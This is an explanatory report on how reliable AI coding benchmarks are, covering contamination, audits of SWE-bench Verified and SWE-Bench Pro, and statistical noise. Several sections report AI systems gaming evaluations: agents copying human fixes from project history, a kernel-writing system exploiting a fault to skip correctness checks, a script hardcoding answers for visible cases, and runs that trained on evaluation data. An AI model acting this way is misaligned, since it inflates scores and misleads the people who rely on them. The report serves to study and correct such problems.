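A problem written after a model's training has ended cannot be in its training data. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the engineer Horace He tried it on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the two groups had been equally easy for it, all ten successes would have fallen in the older group by chance only about once in 185,000 times. Codeforces rated both groups as easy for people, which makes it less likely that the recent problems were simply harder.

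LiveCodeBench made such comparisons routine by collecting problems from programming contests and recording the date of each one, so anyone can score a model only on problems published after its training. In its tests, a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems that the practice site LeetCode published after August 2023, around the time the model's training ended, while several other models' scores stayed fairly steady.

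Testing a model on problems published after its training ended requires knowing that date. A company may state a cut-off date for the main training data but use newer material in later stages of training. The problems also go out of date, because each new model may have trained on last year's contests. Even a new problem may be a variation on an old one, since contest authors often reuse familiar techniques.

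Testing a system during a live contest avoids most of the doubt about whether the problems were published before it was trained. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a specialised version of Nemotron 3 Ultra that attempted the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics during the contest. It had the same time limit, internet restrictions and submission limit as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27.

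The score needed for a gold medal fell from 438.3 in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, which suggests that the new problems were harder for people. An earlier version of the system had scored 502 on the 2025 problems, so there is no sign that the system depended on having seen the problems before. However, the developers had improved the system in the meantime, and it generated and refined many solutions to each problem. The result is strong evidence of ability on new contest problems, but it does not give the success rate of a single attempt.

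Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, applied the same idea to bug reports. His K Prize required teams to submit their systems by 12 March 2025, and the organisers built the test from problems that people reported on GitHub after that date. Konwinski (2025) reports in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that 616 teams entered. ITC.ua reported in July that the winning system solved 9 of the 120 problems, or 7.5%.

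The best systems were then scoring about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, according to All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results*. Konwinski said he did not know whether contamination or the difficulty of the new problems explained the difference. The systems also differed, because the organisers ran the entries offline with limited computing power. *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* explains that this favoured smaller, open models. The winner was also the best of a large field, so even the 7.5% score was probably due in part to luck.

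The result is therefore weak evidence of how contaminated SWE-bench Verified was. It would have been more informative to run the winning system on both the new problems and older GitHub problems chosen in the same way. Konwinski was already planning another round when the first one closed, and he offered $1 million for the first open-source system to exceed 90%.

### Later code in the prompt

Answers can also leak through the material that researchers give the model with the task. Suppose a benchmark requires a function that a programmer wrote in 2019, and the prompt includes related code from the latest version of the project. If another programmer added a nearly identical function in 2022, the model can copy it, which the original programmer could not have done.

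Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation*, built a benchmark called HumanEvo to measure this effect. It contains 400 functions from real projects, half in Python and half in Java. For each function, the researchers restored the project to its state just before a programmer added that function. They then compared the models' scores with the scores they got when the related code came from the latest version. The table shows GPT-4's results with one method of choosing related code, along with the smallest and largest relative drops in the study:

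| Model and language | Latest version | Restored version | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Python | 34.5% | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, Java | 20.5% | 14.5% | 29.3% |
| CodeLlama-34B, Python | 30.0% | 27.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, Java | 18.0% | 7.0% | 61.1% |

Zheng and colleagues describe these results as inflation of 10.0% to 61.1%. The percentages are relative to the higher score, so the largest drop is 11 percentage points.

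The comparison is unusually well controlled because the model and the function it has to write stay the same. Later code does not always help. GPT-4 solved 16 of the Java tasks only with the latest version of the project, but four others only with the restored version. The restored version sometimes contains useful code that someone later deleted.

Restoring a project's files does not change what a model learned in training. The projects are popular and public, so the models may have trained on the functions they had to write. Zheng and colleagues rewrote the function descriptions to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise the surrounding code. SWE-bench has the same limitation, since it also uses each project's code from before the fix.

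### Private code

Companies' internal software offers tasks that are both realistic and unlikely to be in training data. The private tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE serve a similar purpose but come from public projects. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark based on code the firm licensed from other companies. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses that use it set their own tax rates, others rely on an outside service for the rate at each customer's address, and some customers are exempt. The agent has to find out how the existing system handles these cases and repair it.

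In September 2026 the best combination of model and scaffold, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra came second with 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last of the eight with 16.2%. That month Vals AI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, although with a different scaffold.

The benchmark has only ten tasks. Each combination attempted every task eight times, but repeated attempts at one task are little evidence of how a model would do on others. If one model always solves a task and another never does, that task alone makes a difference of ten points between their scores. If all eight attempts at a task usually had the same result, the 95% confidence interval around the leader's 38.8% would run from about 16% to 68%. The order of the top few models could easily change with another ten tasks.

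Specific Labs also has a commercial reason to stress the value of private code for testing models, and outsiders cannot check most of its work. It says that its task instructions are slightly underspecified but that agents can find out everything the tests require. If that is not true of some task, even a perfect programmer might fail it.

Private tasks may not stay private. When researchers test a model through its maker's online service, the company receives the text of the task and any code the agent reads. If the company trains on that material, the test is contaminated.

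### Whether new problems are simply harder

The 80-point difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores cannot all be due to memorization. Real-SWE's tasks involve more services, unfamiliar business rules and shorter instructions. A programmer who had never seen either benchmark would probably also do worse on Real-SWE.

For problems with known dates, researchers can separate difficulty from memory by comparing two models whose training ended at different times. Suppose one model's training data ends in January and another's ends in July, and both attempt problems from that spring and that autumn. In an invented example, they get these scores:

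| | Spring problems | Autumn problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data ends in January | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Training data ends in July | 65% | 45% | −20 points |

The older model could not have seen either set, so its drop of five points suggests that the autumn problems are somewhat harder. The newer model's score falls by 20 points, and the additional 15 points are a rough estimate of how much it gained from having seen the spring problems or something like them. The newer model also leads on the autumn problems, which neither model had seen, so it is still the better of the two.

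The estimate assumes that harder problems would lower both models' scores by the same amount. That may not be true, particularly if one model already scores close to 0% or 100%. LiveCodeBench's results for the DeepSeek model allow a similar comparison with other models. If the later LeetCode problems had simply been harder, the other models' scores should have fallen at the same point.

Dates are less useful for private code, since no model should have seen it. Researchers instead need public tasks to compare with the private ones, matched in size, programming language and clarity of instructions. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* comes closer to this than a comparison between separate benchmarks, because it includes both public projects and a private commercial subset. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%.

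Scale AI interprets the lower scores as a more realistic measure of how well the models generalise. That may be right, but the commercial projects could also be harder to work on. Researchers could test this by timing engineers who know neither set of projects on a sample of tasks from each. If the engineers took about as long on both, the lower scores would be stronger evidence that the models benefit from familiarity with public code.

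### Passing the visible examples

A system can fail hidden tests even on a new task, because it may fit its program too closely to the examples it can see. This was a minor problem in RobustFill, where a program that worked on the four visible examples usually worked on the hidden ones too. The small language helped because it had no conditionals, so a program could not easily store a different answer for each input. Coding agents use general-purpose languages, in which a program can store answers this way.

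*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 large tasks in which a coding agent has to build or improve another agent. In ten of them it starts from nothing. One of these is to build an agent that answers questions about a company's data. The coding agent receives written requirements and two example cases, and can submit its work up to ten times to get a score and comments on those two cases. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases.

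Five models attempted each of these ten tasks once, for a total of 50 attempts. In 11 of them, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so a nearly perfect score on the visible cases was no sign of a better agent.

The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two versions of DeepSeek V4 and a small Qwen model. More capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra, were already available when the benchmark appeared in October 2026 and might do better.

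The small Qwen model produced the clearest example of fitting the visible cases. Its data-analysis agent was a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. It looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran database queries written for those requests. The score on the visible cases rose from 38 to 99 over ten submissions and ended at 96. On five of the hidden cases, the script stopped after a hundredth of a second because it did not recognise the request. On the sixth, it looked for a table that did not exist.

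Fitting the examples only partly explains the low hidden scores. The hidden cases are designed to cover requirements that the two visible ones leave out, so they are a broader and probably harder test. Also, of the 270 hidden runs that Wang and colleagues could trace, 157 produced nothing to grade, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

Five other tasks allow a fairer comparison because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool, so neither set should be harder than the other. In these tasks, the coding agent modifies a working agent to try to raise that agent's score on an existing benchmark, such as one made up of office tasks. On average, the changes raised the score by 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones, a gap too large to be explained by a difference in difficulty.

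Part of the explanation is selection, which also makes the best of ten to-do apps look better than a typical one. The researchers kept whichever of up to five versions scored highest on the visible cases. In 19 of the 25 attempts, that version led the next best by at most one solved case, so chance often decided the choice. The rest seems to come from changes that suited only the visible cases, which Wang and colleagues found in 14 of the 25 attempts. On the office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote special instructions for the types of task it could see, and its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases but lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

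More visible cases did not reliably solve the problem. In an experiment with two of the tasks, going from no visible cases to two raised the average hidden score by about 30 points. Going from two to four made no difference on a translation task and lowered the score on a slide-making task from 33.5 to 15.2. Each average comes from only three attempts, so the drop may be due to chance, but neither task showed further improvement.

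In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a newer DeepSeek model all ten tasks that start from scratch and allowed the finished agents more time per case. The average score was 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the hidden ones. An agent that answered questions about documents scored 98.8 and 81.2, while one that proved theorems scored 100 and 16.7. A customer who saw only the visible scores would have thought both agents excellent. She could have found the difference by testing the finished agents on a few cases of her own that she had held back.

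## Audits that found faults in the benchmarks

A customer who tests an agent on a few of her own cases can read every result and notice if a test is wrong. Few people do this for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, so faulty tests can distort published scores for years. In an audit, people or models search for such faults systematically by comparing each task's instructions with its tests and with the answers the tests accepted or rejected. Audits have found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks that AI companies relied on when announcing new models.

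### Screening SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tests from real projects, where programmers write tests to confirm that one particular fix works, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well. In one task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a setting called `copy` has no effect. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code shows a warning with particular wording. The maintainers chose that wording in a discussion the agent could not see, so OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the task as nearly impossible.

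OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to remove tasks with unclear descriptions or tests that might reject valid fixes. It had 93 Python programmers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three programmers rating each task for both problems. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three saw a severe problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. It kept 500 of the rest, including as many of the longest tasks as possible, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

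OpenAI's GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of the new set, about twice its 16% on the original. Some of the gain could have come from keeping easier tasks, but scores also rose on tasks of similar estimated difficulty. The first audit therefore suggested that SWE-bench had made coding systems look worse than they were.

The reviewers were not necessarily experts in the projects. The best systems at the time also solved only about 20% of SWE-bench, so few machine-written fixes existed that could have exposed an unfair test. OpenAI already warned then that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

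### The tasks that o3 kept failing

SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of announcements of leading models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks:

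| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 82 | 59.4% |

One task with overly strict tests concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Part of pylint draws diagrams of a program's structure, and a user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this put some of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`. The tests begin by loading a function with that name, although the user's report never mentions it. If an agent fixes the diagrams but gives its function another name, the tests crash before they check any diagrams, and the fix counts as a failure.

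The second kind of fault often arises because programmers fix several problems at once. One change to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in the same function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks that OpenAI audited. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full set of 500. Unfair tests are probably rarer among the other 362 tasks, since o3 solved those consistently, but some may have tests that are too weak. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

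Most of the 82 faulty tasks can apparently still be passed. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, above the 83.6% that would be the maximum if all 82 were impossible. That score would leave 15 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so the model would have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. A model can pass an unfair test by guessing the missing detail, inferring it from the surrounding code or reproducing it from training data.

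### Models that remembered the fixes

OpenAI found signs of memorization in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. One task required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that was not explicitly requested in the description. The model's written reasoning included the idea that Django, a popular framework for building websites, might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

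OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for similar memorization. GPT-5 asked the questions, using each task's description, tests and human-written fix, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much information each answer added to what GPT-5 had supplied. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

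All three models reproduced parts of known fixes. GPT-5.2 wrote out one fix after seeing a fragment of the task's description. Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a code comment from that fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone.

A model is very unlikely to guess a comment word for word, so these models had almost certainly seen some of the tasks in training. But OpenAI published selected examples and no count of how many tasks each model remembered, so the examples, like showcase outputs, show that models remembered some tasks but not how often this happens.

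Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested four other models, including GPT-5.1, on SWE-bench Verified. They revealed each task's description a little at a time, and human experts judged whether the model's output included specific details that had not yet been revealed. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and reproduced part of the actual fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is the better guide to memorised answers, because a model trained on Django's code might name the right file from a short hint.

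The same researchers disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They reworded the descriptions, reordered and rewrote parts of the code, and renamed files and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The models then solved 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points fewer tasks. On tasks written after the models' release, similar changes made no difference to the success rate, which suggests that the disguise did not simply make the work harder. Part of the drop may still have occurred because the models could no longer apply what they knew about the projects, rather than because they could no longer recall the answers. A programmer who knew Django well would also struggle if someone renamed its parts, and that knowledge is useful in real work.

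### The replacement and its audit

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its public part contains 731 tasks from 11 projects, and many require changes to several files. Scale AI added written requirements to each task to clarify what the tests check. When OpenAI tested whether models had memorized the tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

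The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected each project, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

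OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty overall and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark. Some of the tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Some instructions left out requirements or contradicted the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space but whose hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

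The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers considered these the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

### What a score of 80.3% could mean

If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored more than about 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

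About 30 of every 100 tasks are broken, and the model passed 80.3 of every 100. If it passed all 30 broken tasks, it solved 50.3 of the 70 sound ones, or 72%. If it passed only 10.3 of the broken tasks, it solved all 70 sound ones. Its success rate on sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%.

The two reviews make it possible to narrow this range with some assumptions. Taking a figure midway between them, about 7 of the 30 broken tasks have weak tests. Suppose the other 23 have tests that may reject correct work, and the model passes all 7 tasks with weak tests. Its success rate on the sound tasks then depends on how often it gets past the unfair tests:

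| Share of the 23 unfair tasks passed | Share of the 70 sound tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 20% | 98% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 78% |

The published 80.3% is lower than the model's success rate on properly graded tasks in the first two cases and slightly higher in the last. Separate pass rates for sound and broken tasks would show which case is closest to the truth.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models compare each benchmark task's description with its tests. They flagged a task if both models concluded that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. In a trial on clear cases, this method flagged 89% of the tasks that people had found unfair and 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro.

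The top 30 systems on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks were harder in other ways too, but the gap was still more than 50 percentage points among tasks of similar difficulty. If the model that scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro also solved 31% of the unfair tasks there, it solved about 95% of the sound ones. This estimate is rough because the two benchmarks involve different models and different kinds of faults.

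### Other audits and Scale AI's repairs

The startup Datacurve reported problems with SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. In May 2026 it took 30 of the benchmark's tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each one three times, and had a language model judge the resulting code. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's tests rejected correct code 24% of the time and accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time. Datacurve published the audit to promote its own benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. The audit relied on a model's judgement and a small number of tasks, but Datacurve, like OpenAI, found that unfair rejections were the more common error.

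*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) required stronger proof in its audit of SWE-Gym, a similar collection of tasks for training agents. A suspected unfair test counted only if it rejected an alternative fix when the auditors ran it. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%, had tests that rejected a correct fix. Two families of models agreed on 963 of these, and only one upheld the other 128. Models still had to decide whether each alternative fix was correct, but OpenAI also found a high rate in 2024, when reviewers flagged 61.1% of the original SWE-bench tasks for possibly unfair tests.

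Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a revised benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and removed 89:

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the answer | 18 | 4 |
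| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. However, about half of the changes concern the grading software or the test environment, and many of these may never have affected a score. Without the first and last rows, the total is 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's figure, though the categories differ.

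The repair team usually changed the instructions, not the tests. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". The revised instructions say to remove ".app". For repairs like this one, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a fix from the new instructions. The team kept the change only if that fix passed the hidden tests.

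On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%. Dan and colleagues also looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system they had tested on the old version had failed 18 of these tasks. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18, so flaws in the old instructions evidently caused many of the earlier failures.

The new scores do not show that these models would complete 99% of a programmer's requests, because the instructions now include details that a busy programmer might leave out, and the models may have seen the projects' fixes in training. The creators acknowledge that their precautions cannot prevent memorisation.

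### Solutions copied from project history

Some systems passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by copying the human-written fix from the project's later history, which the original test environment included. In Datacurve's sample, copied fixes accounted for about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Google's Gemini models copied fixes in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

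Looking up an existing fix is sensible in ordinary work, but a new bug has no existing fix to find. A score that depends on copying therefore overstates how well a system would handle new bugs. Copying can also make comparisons unfair if one company's models do it more often than another's.

A model that copies a solution may still be able to solve the task without copying. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks. The other 114 would account for almost 16 percentage points on the full benchmark.

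In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents because of copied solutions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. DeepSWE also had different tasks and tests, so copying may explain only part of the change. Artificial Analysis has since changed the ranking again, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists three other benchmarks.

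Benchmark operators can prevent this kind of copying. Before it tests a model on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks internet access. The revised SWE-Bench Pro has similar restrictions, and its operators also grade each agent's changes in a fresh copy of the project.

### Sakana AI's faster GPU programs

A faulty evaluation can also lead to an impressive announcement. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites kernels, the small programs that do neural network calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). The company claimed that the new kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, the standard software for this work.

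People outside Sakana AI tested the kernels its system had generated and could not confirm the claimed performance gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company as acknowledging that a fault in its evaluation code had let the system avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases. The company apologised, strengthened the evaluation and promised to revise its paper.

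Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested an improved system in their revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They used 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for CUDA kernels. The average kernel seemed to run 3.13 times as fast as the original code. When they excluded tasks with known faults, the average fell to 1.49, which is still useful but far below the original claim. The paper also introduces a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs. On that benchmark, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

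The system's search method made it especially likely to find faults in the evaluation. It generated many kernels, measured their speed and developed the fastest ones further, so even if very few kernels exploited a fault, one of them was likely to be measured as the fastest.

### Errors in both directions

The copied solutions and the false speed-ups made systems look better than they were, while the unfair tests made them look worse. Researchers have measured both kinds of error in leading systems' results on SWE-bench Verified.

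To estimate how much unfair tests lower scores, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests in the tasks they had flagged, without showing it any agent's work. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired project and accept the human fix. Of 2,186 fixes that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the loosened ones. If all of these were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

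That is an upper limit, because loosened tests can also accept wrong fixes. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected fixes passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those, the fixes the researchers inspected were incomplete.

Stronger tests lower the scores, as EvalPlus showed for HumanEval. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified that rejected 19.78% of the fixes previously accepted from 30 leading systems. The top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and into fifth place, and the new leader scored 65.4%. An earlier study of three systems, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that only 7.8% of accepted fixes were wrong.

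These corrections cannot simply be added together, partly because researchers may disagree about which tests are fair. One new test in SWE-ABS uses a database password that is not text, such as a number, and 25 previously accepted fixes fail it. Yu and colleagues regard those fixes as wrong, but someone who thinks the task's description gave no reason to expect such a password could call the test unfair.

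A large number of faulty tasks therefore doesn't show that models are weaker than their scores suggest. To find out whether a particular system's score is too high or too low, auditors have to examine both the fixes the tests accepted and the ones they rejected. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes those fixes.

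## Repeated runs and full reporting

Even with perfect tests, a system would rarely get the same score twice, because the model picks tokens at random. The score also depends on the scaffold, on how much time and money the evaluators allow, and on the computers that run the agent's code. If a developer runs the test several times and publishes one result, the published score also depends on which run the developer chose. Studies in 2025 and 2026 found that these effects are often as large as the improvements companies announce.

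### Ten runs of the same agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each combination ten times. The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. In one scaffold, the openly available model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, with single runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. If a team got the lowest of these results by chance, made a prompt change that had no effect, and then got the highest, it would report a five-point gain.

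Half of the combinations used temperature 0, at which the software always picks the most probable token. In theory every run should then be identical, but the scores varied just as much. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference decides which one the software picks.

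Two runs of one Django task at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

### The margin of error of a pass rate

If a system solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the interval here is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. With 100 tasks, the margin would be almost 8 points.

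The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger body of work, with one attempt at each. It therefore accounts for luck in the choice of tasks as well as luck in the attempts, and repeated runs reduce only the second. For example, Mistral's Devstral-2 model averaged 63.5% over ten runs in one of the scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues used. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single run, but the ten scores had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points, because the tasks stayed the same and the model solved some of them nearly every time and others almost never. Even an unlimited number of runs would shrink the 95% margin of error only from about 4.2 points to 3.6, and reducing it further would require more tasks.

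Comparing two systems on the same tasks removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks. Suppose that, on a set of 500 tasks, a new version of an agent solves 30 that the old version failed but fails 20 that the old version solved. Its score rises by two percentage points. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(30 + 20)/500, or 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 4.8, and the new version may be no better than the old one.

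More runs help to settle such cases, but the number needed grows quickly as the improvement gets smaller. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical run-to-run variation, researchers need about two runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of five points, nine for two points and 36 for one point. At $1.29 per task, the cost Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5, 36 runs of each of two agents on SWE-bench Verified would come to about $46,000. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that agents complete through a command line, requires at least five attempts per task, while DeepSWE uses four.

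A team that cares about one particular task faces even more variation, because luck does not average out over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, using a million flights the agents never saw. Six pairings of agent and model each made 52 attempts. The scores from a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. A team that compared two pairings using three runs of each would have ranked the weaker one higher 28% to 44% of the time.

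Ten of the 312 attempts broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring attempts, so anyone who chose the top result as a demonstration would have shown one that broke the rules. The top score was 0.8293, while the best attempt that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Suppose ten systems are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any task. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, their scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of five points, and the highest of the ten will average nearly 58%. If a company publishes only that score, it overstates the winner's ability by almost eight points. The bias grows with the number of systems and shrinks with the number of tasks:

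| Equal systems tested | Expected top score on 100 tasks | Expected top score on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 53.4% |
| 27 | 60.0% | 54.5% |

Running one system repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks produces less bias because the scores vary less. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical in the SWE-bench Verified experiment, the best of ten runs would be about 2.3 points above the average.

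The last row of the table uses 27 because that is how many unreleased models Meta was testing on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and it calculates each model's rating from the votes. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish the rating of only one. The ratings measure what people prefer, not whether code works, but the effect of selection is the same.

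Singh and colleagues could not see the ratings of Meta's private models, so they ran an experiment. They submitted the same model twice without telling the site. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so this gap is unsurprising. But a company that published only the higher rating would have gained several places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

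In a simulation, testing more private versions raised the best rating. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase, with about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers recommend that the site publish every rating and limit each company to a fixed number of private tests, such as three at a time.

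Testing 27 versions and releasing the best is an ordinary way to develop a product, and the chosen version may be better than the rest. But its published rating exaggerates the improvement because it includes the luck that helped that version win. A company can remove this bias by retesting the chosen version on new votes or tasks.

### Scaffolds, costs and machines

Changing the scaffold can improve results greatly or hardly at all. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Lewis on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the model could take in only a small amount of text at once. Changing how the scaffold managed that text raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. But a study at Shandong University, which Dickson (2026) describes in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, found no measurable difference between the most elaborate and the simplest of three scaffolds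 on nearly 500 tasks. The third did worse. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed about 13% of the outcomes, and so did running the same scaffold again. A good scaffold probably helps most when the model is weak or can take in little text at once.

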